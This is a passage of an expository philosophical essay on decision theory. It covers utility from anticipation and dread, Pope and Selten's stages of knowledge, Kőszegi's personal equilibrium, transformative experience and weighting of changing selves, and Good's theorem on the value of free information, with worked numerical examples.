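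Some gambles can be impossible because of when a person learns the outcome, even if feelings play no part. Pope and Selten imagine someone who will die in the first, second or third period and who sees at the start of each period what it holds. She cannot face a gamble between dying in the first period and dying in the third, because she would know the result immediately. She can only face gambles between the second period and the third. If she always prefers the better chance of a longer life, expected utility describes her choices, but utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 for the three lifespans fit them just as well as 0, 0.9 and 1. The method that measured the value of a holiday in Bangkok cannot settle which is right, because it needs a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

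The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites a 2018 result by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu that gives essentially the same theorem as Savage's with only two distinct *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Those two could be knowing from the start that one will get $2,400 and knowing from the start that one will get nothing, so the theorem no longer requires anyone to be disappointed by an outcome they were certain of. But the sure-thing principle still compares acts that keep one consequence and vary the others, and changing the payout on the other tickets usually changes what a loser had expected.

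Jeffrey's theory avoids this obstacle because it assigns desirabilities only to propositions that the agent thinks could be true, and "I get $0 for certain, after expecting $825" is not one of them. His formula could therefore represent the patient who preferred not to take a test, once the worlds included her beliefs.

### Which differences may count?

Broome answers the emptiness problem by limiting redescription. In his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is not rational for Maurice to care which alternative he turned down, staying at home is a single outcome, and his preferences are circular after all. Broome also considers a version that lets Maurice distinguish the two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them, so that he can avoid the circle only by changing one of his other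 preferences.

Dread passes this test fairly easily. Worry is unpleasant, so it is rational to prefer an outcome without it, other things being equal. The test's implications are less clear when the worry is unreasonable, as when someone dreads a flight because it leaves from gate 13. Her dread is unpleasant, which gives her a reason to avoid it, but the gate gives her no reason to be afraid. To apply Broome's test, we need a way to decide which of these facts counts.

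Baccelli and Mongin find a related ambiguity in the word "rational". A preference can be rational in the thin sense that it fits the agent's other preferences, or in the thick sense that the agent's desires are themselves justified. They also cite James Dreier's objection that a good reason for distinguishing two outcomes does not make someone's choices rational if the person didn't choose for that reason. Maurice, for example, may have contradicted himself without ever thinking about cowardice.

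Dreier would distinguish two outcomes only if the agent prefers one to the other. His test is to ask Maurice whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home having turned down Rome. Maurice can never face this choice, but if he prefers staying at home, his dislike of staying at home after turning down mountaineering is presumably about cowardice. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences, but because she is homesick in Rome only when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would always rather go mountaineering than stay at home, so she fails the test although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every distinction an agent might draw, but then an agent would have to compare a great many impossible alternatives to count as rational.

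A third proposal, based on work by Philip Pettit, distinguishes outcomes by the properties the agent desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it differs much in practice from Dreier's. They prefer Dreier's proposal of the three, but allow an observer to use Broome's instead when asking the agent is impractical or unnecessary.

An observer often has evidence of dread besides the agent's choice and explanation. In the experiment by Berns and colleagues, the people who took a stronger shock to avoid waiting also showed a distinctive pattern of brain activity while they waited. Such measurements can help show whether a feeling is real, which is most of what Dreier's criterion requires, but not whether it is reasonable to act on that feeling.

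### Pope's stages of knowledge

The economist Robin Pope instead gives up the independence axiom. In her Stages of Knowledge Ahead Theory (SKAT), agents value an option by following how their knowledge of the future changes. In the *pre-decision stage*, they do not know what they will choose. In the *pre-outcome stage*, they have chosen but do not know what will happen. The *post-outcome stage* begins when they find out, even if the outcome itself is still to come. For the patient with the nerve disease, the pre-outcome stage lasts 46 months, and he then spends four months knowing what is about to happen to him. An option whose outcome is certain from the start has no pre-outcome stage.

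*Primary satisfactions*, such as being able to see, come from an outcome itself, whatever its probability was and whenever the agent learned of it. *Secondary satisfactions* depend on the odds or on when the uncertainty resolves. Some are emotional, such as hope and fear (Pope uses "satisfactions" for bad effects too). Others are material, as when a business owner cannot promise to repay a loan because she doesn't know whether a deal will succeed. Secondary satisfactions derive from primary ones, since nobody can fear going blind unless being blind would be bad. The agent therefore has to work out the primary ones first.

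The material kind is easy to overlook. Someone who refuses an uncertain income may seem averse to risk when she is refusing because no bank will lend to her until the uncertainty is over. Under SKAT, the person modelling her decision must list her inability to borrow separately from her worry. In the notation used earlier, u(s, a) covers the primary satisfactions, and anything that varies with the knowledge base K is secondary.

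SKAT has no formula for combining the two kinds of satisfaction. Pope and Selten consider axioms far less important than a careful inventory of everything that affects the agent in a particular decision. The inventory is useful, but on its own it rules out no choices, because one can always add another secondary satisfaction. SKAT therefore faces the emptiness problem as much as redescription does, and it needs the same remedy, an independent account of how the feelings depend on the odds.

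### A proof about timing

Pope and Selten also offer a proof that standard expected utility theory cannot represent preferences about when news arrives. Let V(p, t) be the value of a gamble with odds p that resolves at time t, and V(x) the value of getting x for certain. The proof has two premises.

The first is that value is linear in the probabilities at every resolution time. For each outcome x and time t there is a number z(x, t) such that

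V(p, t) = Σ p(x) × z(x, t).

The second is that timing stops mattering as an outcome becomes certain. Someone who is almost sure of passing an exam should care very little about when the result arrives, and less and less as the chance of failing approaches zero.

Take any gamble p that resolves at time t, and any outcome x that it might produce. Form a new gamble q that gives x with probability 1 − ε and gives the odds p with probability ε, with everything resolving at t. By the first premise,

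V(q, t) = (1 − ε) × z(x, t) + ε × V(p, t).

As ε shrinks to zero, the right side approaches z(x, t). By the second premise, the left side approaches V(x). So z(x, t) = V(x), whatever t is. Putting this back into the first formula gives

V(p, t) = Σ p(x) × V(x),

which does not contain t. An agent that satisfies both premises never cares when it gets the news.

When there are only two outcomes, we can see why by plotting a gamble's value against the chance of winning, with one graph for each resolution time. Linearity makes each graph a straight line. The second premise makes these lines meet at both ends, where the outcome is certain, so they are all the same line.

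Since people do care about timing, we must give up one premise, and Pope and Selten give up linearity. If we keep linearity and give up the other premise instead, any unresolved question might lower the agent's utility by 0.1, however small the doubt. A win that is worth 1 when certain would then be worth just under 0.9 at a probability of 99.9999 per cent. Some people may feel like this while waiting for a doctor to confirm good news. But a value that jumps at certainty conflicts with the idea behind the continuity axiom, so a defender of the standard axioms can hardly accept it.

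### Does the proof apply to Kreps and Porteus?

Pope and Selten believe that the proof refutes Kreps and Porteus, whose model has agents who can prefer early or late news. They claim that Kreps and Porteus's axioms imply the first premise. We can check this claim with the model's formula. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let the transformation be f(x) = x². A gamble with probability p of winning is then worth p if it resolves early and p² if it resolves late.

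| Chance of winning | Early resolution | Late resolution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Timing matters for every real gamble, and it matters less as the outcome becomes more certain, so the second premise holds. The first premise fails because p² is not linear. Rescaling the agent's values does not help, because any scale that keeps the early values linear can change only the zero point and the unit, and p² stays curved under both changes.

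Kreps and Porteus do assume independence at each date, which is probably why the claim looks right. The agent ranks late gambles against each other by their expected utility, since squaring positive numbers preserves their order. So late gambles have linear values on one scale, and early gambles have linear values on another. Pope and Selten's first premise requires a single scale that works for both, even when the agent compares an early gamble with a late one, and the axioms do not imply that one exists. Their proof is valid, but it does not apply to Kreps and Porteus's model.

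The example of their patient is a better objection. All three of his gambles resolve after 46 months, so Kreps and Porteus's agent would rank them by expected utility, and would have to rank going without treatment between the real treatment and the imaginary one. No choice of f can change that, because f preserves the order of the gambles it transforms.

Pope and Selten also ask why anyone should accept independence among gambles that resolve at the same time. Defenders usually treat a mixture of two gambles as a two-step lottery, in which a coin toss decides which gamble the agent will face. The agent would then learn the result of the toss before the outcome of the gamble. But the patient who refuses treatment never learns of any such toss, and in his case the mixing weights are just coefficients in a calculation. Consumers can rationally rank a half-and-half mixture of two baskets of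 goods below either basket, and Pope and Selten see no reason why averaging two sets of probabilities should be different.

### Weaker forms of independence

Dillenberger and Raymond specify when the agent learns the outcome of mixing. They consider two-stage lotteries, in which the agent learns something in period 1 and the rest in period 2. In a mixture of two such lotteries, a biased coin decides which one the agent gets, and the agent learns the result of the toss in period 1.

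If a fair coin decided today between the real treatment and the imaginary one, the patient would know at once which disability to prepare for. The prospect would be worth 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.145, midway between the values of the two treatments. Going without treatment gives him the same overall odds, but he doesn't know which disability to prepare for, and this option is worth only 0.045. He satisfies independence for mixtures whose result he learns early and violates it only for mixtures whose result remains unknown.

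Dillenberger and Raymond prove that each class of belief-based utility corresponds to its own version of the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers one two-stage lottery to another, and we mix both with the same third lottery. The classes differ in when the agent must still prefer the mixture that contains the first lottery.

| Class of utility | When mixing must preserve the preference |
|---|---|
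| Posterior-anticipatory: beliefs at the end of each period count | Always |
| Prior-anticipatory: beliefs at the start of each period count | When the two lotteries compared have the same overall odds |
| General additive: changes in belief may also count | When all three lotteries have the same overall odds |

Every class also requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences. The prior-anticipatory and general additive classes need one more condition, which keeps comparisons between different overall odds consistent. Suppose P and Q share one set of overall odds, and R and S share another. If P is at least as good as R, and Q is at least as good as S, then a coin toss between P and Q must be at least as good as the same toss between R and S. The posterior-anticipatory class doesn't need this as a separate condition, because full independence for two-stage lotteries implies it.

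The weakest version still limits how people may choose between sources of news. If a patient prefers medical test A to test B, she must also prefer a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of test C to a 60 per cent chance of B and a 40 per cent chance of C. But she may rank the tests differently when she is probably ill than when she is probably well.

A prior-anticipatory agent can make Allais's choices because the intermediate version does not apply to the choice between lotteries 1 and 2, which have different overall odds. An agent with posterior-anticipatory utility has to respect independence in that choice too, so it cannot make Allais's choices if it learns everything in period 1.

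An agent that cares about changes in belief can violate even the intermediate version. The agent described earlier loses utility equal to twice any fall in its chances and gains utility equal to any rise. With an even chance of a prize, learning the result lowers its expected utility by 0.25 whenever the news comes, so it is indifferent between a lottery with immediate news and one with late news. If a fair coin toss then decides between each of these lotteries and a certain win, the overall chance of winning is 3/4.

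With immediate news, the chance of winning rises by 1/4 three times in four and falls by 3/4 otherwise, which is worth 0.1875 − 0.375 = −0.1875. With late news, the coin toss moves the chance up to 1 or down to 1/2, which is worth 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. Half the time the agent then faces an even chance, which adds 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, for a total of −0.25. The agent now prefers immediate news, although mixing both options with the same certain win should have left it indifferent. The weakest version allows this preference because the certain win has different overall odds from the lotteries it was mixed with.

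Kreps and Porteus's preferences belong to the posterior-anticipatory class. They satisfy independence both for mixtures whose result the agent learns in period 1 and among gambles that stay unresolved until period 2. The patient's preferences violate only independence among the unresolved gambles, so a posterior-anticipatory utility function can represent them. Dillenberger and Raymond show that the posterior-anticipatory class consists of exactly those preferences that are both additive belief-based and *recursive*. An agent with recursive preferences first replaces each gamble it might face in period 2 with a sure outcome it considers equally good, and then values the lottery over those outcomes.

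The versions also require different tests. An experimenter can refute the general additive model by offering different kinds of news at fixed odds, as in the raffle experiments. Recursive preferences as a class are consistent with any choices at fixed odds, so testing them requires varying the odds as well.

### Coherent preferences and permissible ones

Whether utility from anticipation is compatible with the axioms therefore depends on what the outcomes describe. If outcomes are only sums of money or states of health, such utility generally violates the ordinary independence axiom, though it can satisfy one of Dillenberger and Raymond's weaker versions. If outcomes include feelings of anticipation, the agent can maximise expected utility, but the standard theorems then require it to rank some options that could not exist. In both cases the agent's preferences can be coherent, meaning that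 they fit together according to stated rules.

Satisfying the axioms does not show that preferences are *permissible*. The traveller who dreads gate 13 could satisfy every axiom in the table, and pay exactly what avoiding the dread is worth to her, whether or not her dread makes sense. A person can also have good reason to dread something and still have incoherent preferences. A patient with a sensible fear of bad news might pay on Monday to get a test result sooner and pay on Tuesday to delay it, with the same odds and the same feelings on both days.

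Broome doubts that we can separate the two questions. He argues against the *moderate Humean* (after David Hume), who holds that no preference is irrational on its own and that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with one another. If she allows every redescription of outcomes, consistency rules out no set of preferences. If she forbids some, she has to say that it is irrational to care about certain differences, which contradicts her view that no individual preference is irrational.

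Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that already captures what matters to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. We can therefore ask whether a description captures what the agent cares about without asking whether he ought to care about it. This reply works better for anticipation than for Maurice's excuses, because hope and dread are events in a person's life that others can ask about and partly measure. If the patient spends 46 months in distress, a description that leaves the distress out is inaccurate, even if a calmer man would have refused the treatment.

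## What if a choice changes the expectations or tastes that decide it?

The patient with the nerve disease worries about odds that depend on his illness and its treatment. But what people look forward to or dread often depends on what they will do later. Someone who expects to abandon an exercise programme, for instance, may lose the energy to start it. If my expectations affect my utility, the dependence is circular, because what I choose depends on what I expect, and what I expect depends on what I will choose.

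An agent with ordinary utility can plan a series of choices by working backwards, finding the best last choice, then the best choice before it, and so on. This no longer works if the best last choice depends on what the agent expected beforehand. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, tests whole plans instead. His agent forms an expectation in the first period, which it cannot undo, and chooses in the second. Let u(y | x) be the utility of getting y after expecting x. A plan to choose x is a *personal equilibrium* if

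u(x | x) ≥ u(y | x) for every available option y.

In other words, if the agent expected to carry out the plan, it would want to carry it out.

The definition requires the agent to predict its own behaviour correctly. Kőszegi admits that this is a strong assumption, but most game theory makes the stronger assumption that people correctly predict one another. The requirement also stops the agent from choosing its beliefs for comfort, which someone who enjoys optimism might like to do.

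### Buying a mug

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) applies the idea to shopping. Its consumer cares about what she gets and how it compares with what she recently expected. She compares each good separately, and losses affect her more than gains of the same size.

Suppose a mug is worth 10 to her and costs 12. Relative to her expectations, a gain adds its size to her utility and a loss subtracts twice its size. If she expected to buy the mug and doesn't, she gains the 12 she had expected to spend but loses a mug worth 10, for a total of 12 − 20 = −8. If she expected not to buy it and does, the purchase itself gives her 10 − 12 = −2, the unexpected mug adds 10, and the unexpected expense subtracts 24, for a total of −16.

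| | Buys | Does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | −2 | −8 |
| Expected not to buy | −16 | 0 |

Both plans are personal equilibria because she buys if she expects to buy and keeps her money if she expects not to. The same is true at any price between about 6.67 and 15. Below that range she buys regardless of what she expected, and above it she never buys.

Not buying is the better plan, because it gives her 0 instead of −2. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that someone who can make any plan she will carry out should choose the best of them, which they call her *preferred personal equilibrium*. If the price is certain, this shopper buys the mug when it costs less than 10 and not when it costs more, just as she would if she had no feelings about gains and losses.

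Uncertain prices can change her behaviour even if she plans as well as possible. Suppose she thought the mug would be either free or far too expensive, but the actual price falls in between. She will pay up to about 6.67 if she thought a free mug was very unlikely, 8.33 if she thought it had an even chance, and almost 10 if she was nearly sure of it. The more she expected to have the mug, the more she minds going without it, which Kőszegi and Rabin call the *attachment effect*.

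The price she expected to pay also matters. If she was sure the mug would cost 3 and then finds a higher price, she will pay up to 11. If she was sure it would cost 6, she will pay up to 12, because less of the expense is unexpected. Expecting a lower price can therefore make her less willing to pay a high one, which is called the *comparison effect*.

An opportunity to buy can even leave her worse off. Suppose the mug will be free or cost 5, with equal probability. Her only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices. She will take a free mug, and since she expects she may get one, leaving without it would feel like a loss. The purchase itself raises her utility by 7.5 on average, but comparing the price she pays with the one she might have paid lowers it by 1.25. If losses counted more than seven times as much as gains, the comparison would lower it by more than 7.5, and she would be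 better off if the shop were closed.

### When the better plan is out of reach

The preferred personal equilibrium assumes the agent can choose its expectations from among the plans it would carry out. Kőszegi doubts this is always possible. A person who has become pessimistic about life may be too listless to study or exercise, and so prove her pessimism right. She may know that an optimist in her position would have the energy to do both and be happier, but knowing this doesn't make her optimistic. Changing plans can also be unpleasant in itself. A shopper who has looked forward to the mug all week would have to give up the idea of owning it before she could benefit from expecting not to buy it.

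A small change in mood can determine which expectations about one's own choice turn out to be correct. In a simple version of one of Kőszegi's examples, a person chooses an effort between 0 and 10 and aims for the level she expected, adjusted for her mood. If a good mood adds 0.1, an expectation of 6 leads to an effort of 6.1, so the expectation is wrong. The only correct expectation is 10, because she cannot go any higher. If a bad mood subtracts 0.1, the only correct expectation is 0.

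Options the agent does not choose can matter too. Kőszegi describes an athlete who must decide how to train after knee surgery. The table gives her utility for each combination of what she expected to do and what she does.

| Expected | Trainer | Hard training alone | Half-hearted training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Hard training alone | 14 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
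| Half-hearted training | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| No training | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If she can only train hard alone or not train at all, both plans are personal equilibria. If she can also train half-heartedly, training hard is no longer an equilibrium, because if she expected to train hard, she would prefer to train half-heartedly. Half-hearted training isn't an equilibrium either, so she ends up not training. If she can hire a trainer instead of training half-heartedly, not training is no longer an equilibrium, because if she expected not to train, she would hire the trainer. But if she expected to hire the trainer, she would prefer to train hard alone, which is her only equilibrium. If all four options are available, her only personal equilibria involve choosing at random.

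This flexibility raises the worry that the theory could explain any behaviour, since an observer sees choices and not expectations. *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) examines what choices can reveal when the options are fixed and involve no uncertainty. One restriction follows from the definition of personal equilibrium. A new option can give the agent a reason to abandon a plan, but it cannot make an existing plan easier to sustain. If the athlete would abandon a plan to train hard when her only alternative is not to train, adding a trainer cannot make that plan an equilibrium. Seeing her train hard only when the trainer was available would not refute the theory, because both plans are equilibria without the trainer and she may have followed the worse one. To refute it, an observer would also need evidence that, without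 the trainer, she would abandon the plan to train hard even when she expected to follow it.

### Other people's expectations

In ordinary game theory, each player's utility depends on what everyone does. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (2010, first published in 1989), Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti also let it depend on what players believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. They call the result a *psychological game*.

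Suppose a taxi passenger can leave a $5 tip. If she doesn't, she feels guilty about disappointing the driver, and the guilt is as bad as losing $8 times the probability she thinks he assigned to a tip. If he is certain she will tip and she knows it, not tipping would feel as bad as losing $8, so she tips. If he is certain she won't and she knows it, she feels no guilt and keeps her money. Both outcomes are *psychological equilibria*, because each person does what is best given their beliefs and those beliefs are correct. The money at stake is the same in both cases, so a game in which her utility depended only on whether she tipped could not represent the difference.

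Geanakoplos and colleagues assume that only beliefs at the start of the game enter a player's utility. But suppose the driver carries a heavy suitcase up four flights of stairs, and the passenger concludes that he must be expecting a tip after all. Her guilt now depends on a belief she formed during the game. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extends the theory to beliefs that players revise as they play.

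Kőszegi describes personal equilibrium as a version of this idea for one person at different times. Her utility depends on what she expected her later self to do. But in his version, she can act early to change those expectations. If the shopper leaves her purse at home, she can no longer expect to buy the mug, so she won't feel its absence as a loss.

### Playing safe and then taking the risk

Caplin and Leahy's agent has a different problem, because the feelings its plan causes are over before it acts on the plan. Suppose an investor will choose between bonds and shares next year. Bonds will give her a utility of 4, and shares will give her 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5. If she expects to choose shares, a year of anxiety will lower her utility by 2. Today she therefore prefers bonds, worth 4 in total, to shares, worth 3.

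By the time she chooses, the anxious year is over and she can't change it. Shares are worth 5 to her and bonds only 4, so she chooses shares. If she foresees this today, she cannot reassure herself by planning to buy bonds. She will spend the year anxious and then take the risk, for a total of 3 instead of 4. A contract that commits her to bonds would therefore be worth 1 to her.

Many experiments find the opposite change, with people more willing to take a distant risk than a close one. Caplin and Leahy's theory is compatible with that finding if people agree to the risk before the dread starts and give too little weight to how bad the dread will be. The direction of the reversal depends on when the dread occurs relative to the choices.

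Kőszegi shows that the investor's problem can arise even if her earlier and later selves have the same utility function, so that the later self still cares about the earlier anxiety. In his example, someone going to a restaurant prefers a plan to eat a light meal over a plan to eat a rich one, but would most like to expect a light meal and then surprise herself with a rich one. Suppose that expecting and eating a light meal is worth 2, expecting and eating a rich one is worth 1, expecting a light meal but eating a rich one is worth 3, and expecting a rich meal but eating a light one is worth 0. If she expected a light meal, she would order the rich one, since 3 is more than 2, so she cannot correctly expect a light meal. She therefore expects the rich one, orders it and gets only 1. When she orders, she cares just as much about what she expected as she did before, but she can no longer change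 it.

In this example, a rich meal is worth 1 more to her than a light one, whichever she expected, but the shopper's expectation changes how much the purchase is worth. Caplin and Leahy exclude such effects by adding up utility over the two periods. Pope and Selten point out that this relies on an axiom under which only the chances of each emotional state in each period matter, not which states occur together. Suppose someone is equally likely to be hopeful or resigned this year, and equally likely to succeed or fail next year. As long as those chances stay the same, the axiom requires them to be indifferent between failing after being hopeful and failing after being resigned, though anyone who hates having their hopes dashed would prefer to fail after being resigned.

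Kőszegi allows such combinations but proves that they can produce only three kinds of unusual behaviour. An agent whose expectations affect its utility might have several self-sustaining plans and strictly prefer whichever one it expects to carry out. It might be inconsistent over time, or it might care about receiving information it cannot use. If it does none of these things, it makes the same choices as an agent that cares only about physical outcomes. The proof assumes that, whatever the agent expected, physical outcomes can raise its later utility without limit.

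An agent can enjoy anticipation without being time-inconsistent. *Intertemporal consumption with anticipating, remembering, and experiencing selves* presents a model in which people enjoy looking forward to consumption and remembering it, and an internal commitment keeps them to their plans. In quarterly data on Spanish households' purchases, utility from anticipation was important for explaining spending patterns, but time inconsistency was not strictly necessary. The data cover ordinary purchases, so they don't show that people facing a frightening risk would also keep to their plans.

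### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In all these examples, the agent can work out how each outcome would feel after each expectation. Whether the shopper prefers to buy depends on what she expected, but the four numbers in her table stay the same, so she can use them to compare her two plans. Some choices lack this fixed standard because they change what the person values or involve experiences she cannot imagine beforehand.

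The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person learns from it what something is like and could not have learned this any other way. Tasting a new kind of fruit is a minor example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Paul argues that having a first child is usually both.

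Paul's argument applies to someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what each life would be like for her. To compare the two lives by expected utility, she has to assign a value to being a parent. That value depends largely on what it is like to be the parent of her own child, which she cannot know until she has one. Without that value, she cannot choose rationally by this method. Her tastes may also change once she has the child, so even an accurate estimate by her present standards may not match how she will value her life then.

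Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally whether to become parents, based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Someone might also decide for reasons that have little to do with her own experience, such as a duty to her family. But Paul thinks this would be a large departure from how people normally decide.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't value it. People can know that a shark attack would be terrible without having survived one. A prospective parent also knows a good deal about lost sleep, expense and affection, even if she has never felt what she would feel for her own child. The argument is strongest where that unfamiliar feeling could outweigh everything she knows about.

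### Asking parents and estimating the odds

She could ask people who already have children. In a 2015 reply to Paul, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that testimony can give someone enough knowledge to make this decision, even though she cannot imagine the experience. People rely on testimony for other unfamiliar things, such as whether an operation is painful. If most parents who resemble her say that having children made their lives better, that is evidence that it would improve hers too.

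Parents' testimony is harder to use than a report about an operation. Parents disagree, and she can't easily tell which of them she resembles in the relevant ways. Their overall verdicts are also remembered utility, which can differ from how an experience felt at the time, as the colonoscopy trial showed. And they judge by the tastes they have now. Paul compares the choice to an offer to become a vampire from friends who have already become vampires and all recommend it. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that a new vampire will be glad of the change, but it does not settle whether someone who is still human should want to be glad about drinking blood.

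Paul also objects that someone who defers to other people's reports no longer makes a deeply personal choice from her own point of view. This objection seems too strong when she treats the reports only as evidence. A prospective parent can use them to estimate how she would feel and still decide for herself how much those feelings matter.

Such estimates don't have to be certain. In *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul that an agent can treat its own utilities as one more thing it is unsure about. It then assigns probabilities to them and averages. If b(s, u) is the probability that the state is s and the agent's utility function is u, the value of an act is

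V(a) = Σ b(s, u) × u(s, a),

where the sum covers every combination of a state and a possible utility function.

Suppose a woman is confident that a life without children would be worth 5 to her. She thinks parenthood has a 50 per cent chance of being worth 9, a 30 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −3. The expected value of parenthood is 4.5 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 5.4, so she should have a child. She can work this out without knowing which of the three values is right or imagining the experience that would produce it.

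But her decision is sensitive to these estimates. If she moves a tenth of the probability from the best possibility to the worst, the expected value falls to 4.2 and she should remain childless. The obvious source for her probabilities is testimony, so this reply has the same weaknesses as testimony. She also cannot try being a parent for a month to improve her estimates. These difficulties are common in important decisions under uncertainty, and they make the choice hard but not irrational.

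The method works less well if her tastes will change. The 9 might be how much she would value being a parent after becoming one, while her present self would value the same life at 3. In that case she has one utility function now and will have another later, rather than being uncertain about a single function. She needs to know how much each of the two should count.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

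Pettigrew takes up this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person at different times as a series of selves with different utility functions. To decide, she takes a weighted average of their utilities in each state and then chooses the act with the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σ b(s) × [w₁u₁(s, a) + w₂u₂(s, a) + …].

The probabilities b(s) are the ones she has now, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on represent how much each self counts. Her choice can affect which selves there will be, so the future self in the calculation may depend on the act.

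Suppose that at twenty the woman wanted a large family, but at thirty-five she values her freedom more. If she has a child, she will come to value being a parent highly, and if she doesn't, she will be content without one. For simplicity, suppose she knows all this.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Has no child | 2 | 6 | 7 |

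If only her present self counts, she should not have a child. If only her future self counts, she should, since 9 is more than 7. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, having a child is worth 0.8 + 1.5 + 3.6 = 5.9 and not having one is worth 0.2 + 3.0 + 2.8 = 6.0, so she should not have one. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her past self, the values become 6.4 and 5.6, so she should have one.

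Pettigrew does not think that rationality dictates one correct set of weights. One could give more weight to selves that share more of one's present character and concerns, but this would reduce the influence of the future parent because parenthood changes people so much. Giving weight to the past self is also controversial. A woman who spent years preparing for a family may feel that she owes something to that plan, while another may feel no obligation to a wish she has outgrown. Whether a past self's wishes for the future should count is a separate question from whether past pain should count.

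The average also requires a common scale for the different selves. Doubling all the future self's numbers would not change any decision that self made alone. But with the original weights, it would raise the value of having a child to 9.5 and the value of not having one to 8.8, which reverses the decision. The woman needs a way to compare how much her selves care, for example by finding an experience that she can reasonably assume matters equally to all of them. She also has to compare the future parent with the future non-parent, although only one of them will exist.

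Giving weight to future tastes can also favour changing them for the worse. Imagine a drug that would make the woman want only to count blades of grass, a life her future self would value at 10. If only future selves count, she should take the drug rather than have a child, since 10 is more than 9. If her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first two give that life no value, the drug is worth only 4 and she should refuse it. The weight on her present self leads her to refuse the drug, but it also counts against having a child. If she thinks learning to love a child is a better change than learning to love counting grass, she has to include that difference in the utilities or the weights, because the averaging rule treats both changes alike.

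## Would such an agent avoid the truth or deceive itself?

If an agent's utility depends on what she believes, she could raise it by changing her beliefs, or protect it by avoiding anything that might change them for the worse. A drug that changes what she wants can similarly raise her future utility without improving anything else in her life. An agent with ordinary utility has no such reason to avoid the truth, and a well-known theorem implies that it should never turn down free information.

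### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse, who could work out its chance of winning from the jockey's identity alone or from that and many other facts. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability, since each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using the second probability. Ramsey had sketched a similar argument in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related one in 1931.

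The theorem compares choosing now with making a free observation first. For each act j and each possible result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j after k. An agent that chooses now must use one act whatever the result, so its expected utility is at most max_j Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result, so its expected utility can reach Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second number is never smaller than the first, because the observer could use the same act after every result. It is larger if no single act is best after every result.

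For the walker and her forecaster, f takes these values:

| | Forecast dry | Forecast rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Best act for each forecast | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the observer to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. The government gets the best result in every state, so it does at least as well as it would with the best single regime for the whole country.

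Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The proof uses Savage's version of expected utility, in which the agent weights the states by their unconditional probabilities. It also assumes that observing changes neither the state nor the outcomes of the available acts. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to scramble his reasoning after the experiment has no reason to want the result.

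Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when experience shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain, provided that the agent's expected future probabilities equal its present ones.

Ahmed and Salow question another assumption, that the agent's possible pieces of evidence never overlap. They imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the viewer will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and will lose. If the position is even, the viewer will bet on odd and lose too. Someone who foresees this should refuse to look. Whether a glance gives overlapping evidence is disputed, but the example shows that the theorem depends on the assumption.

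The theorem can also fail in Jeffrey's theory, where the value of an act is how welcome the news of performing it would be. Skyrms adapts Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Jeffrey's agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there.

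Suppose the experimenter first offers a free look inside the opaque box. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, the agent expects $900,000 without the look and $101,000 with it. It therefore declines the look, even though its utility doesn't depend on its knowledge.

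The proof assumes that acts lead to the same consequences before and after the observation, and this assumption fails when utility has the form u(s, K, a). The proof uses the same utility for getting wet whether or not the walker has heard the forecast. If knowledge affects utility, an agent that has looked can no longer do exactly what it would have done without looking, because it now acts with different knowledge.

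### How useful must a test be?

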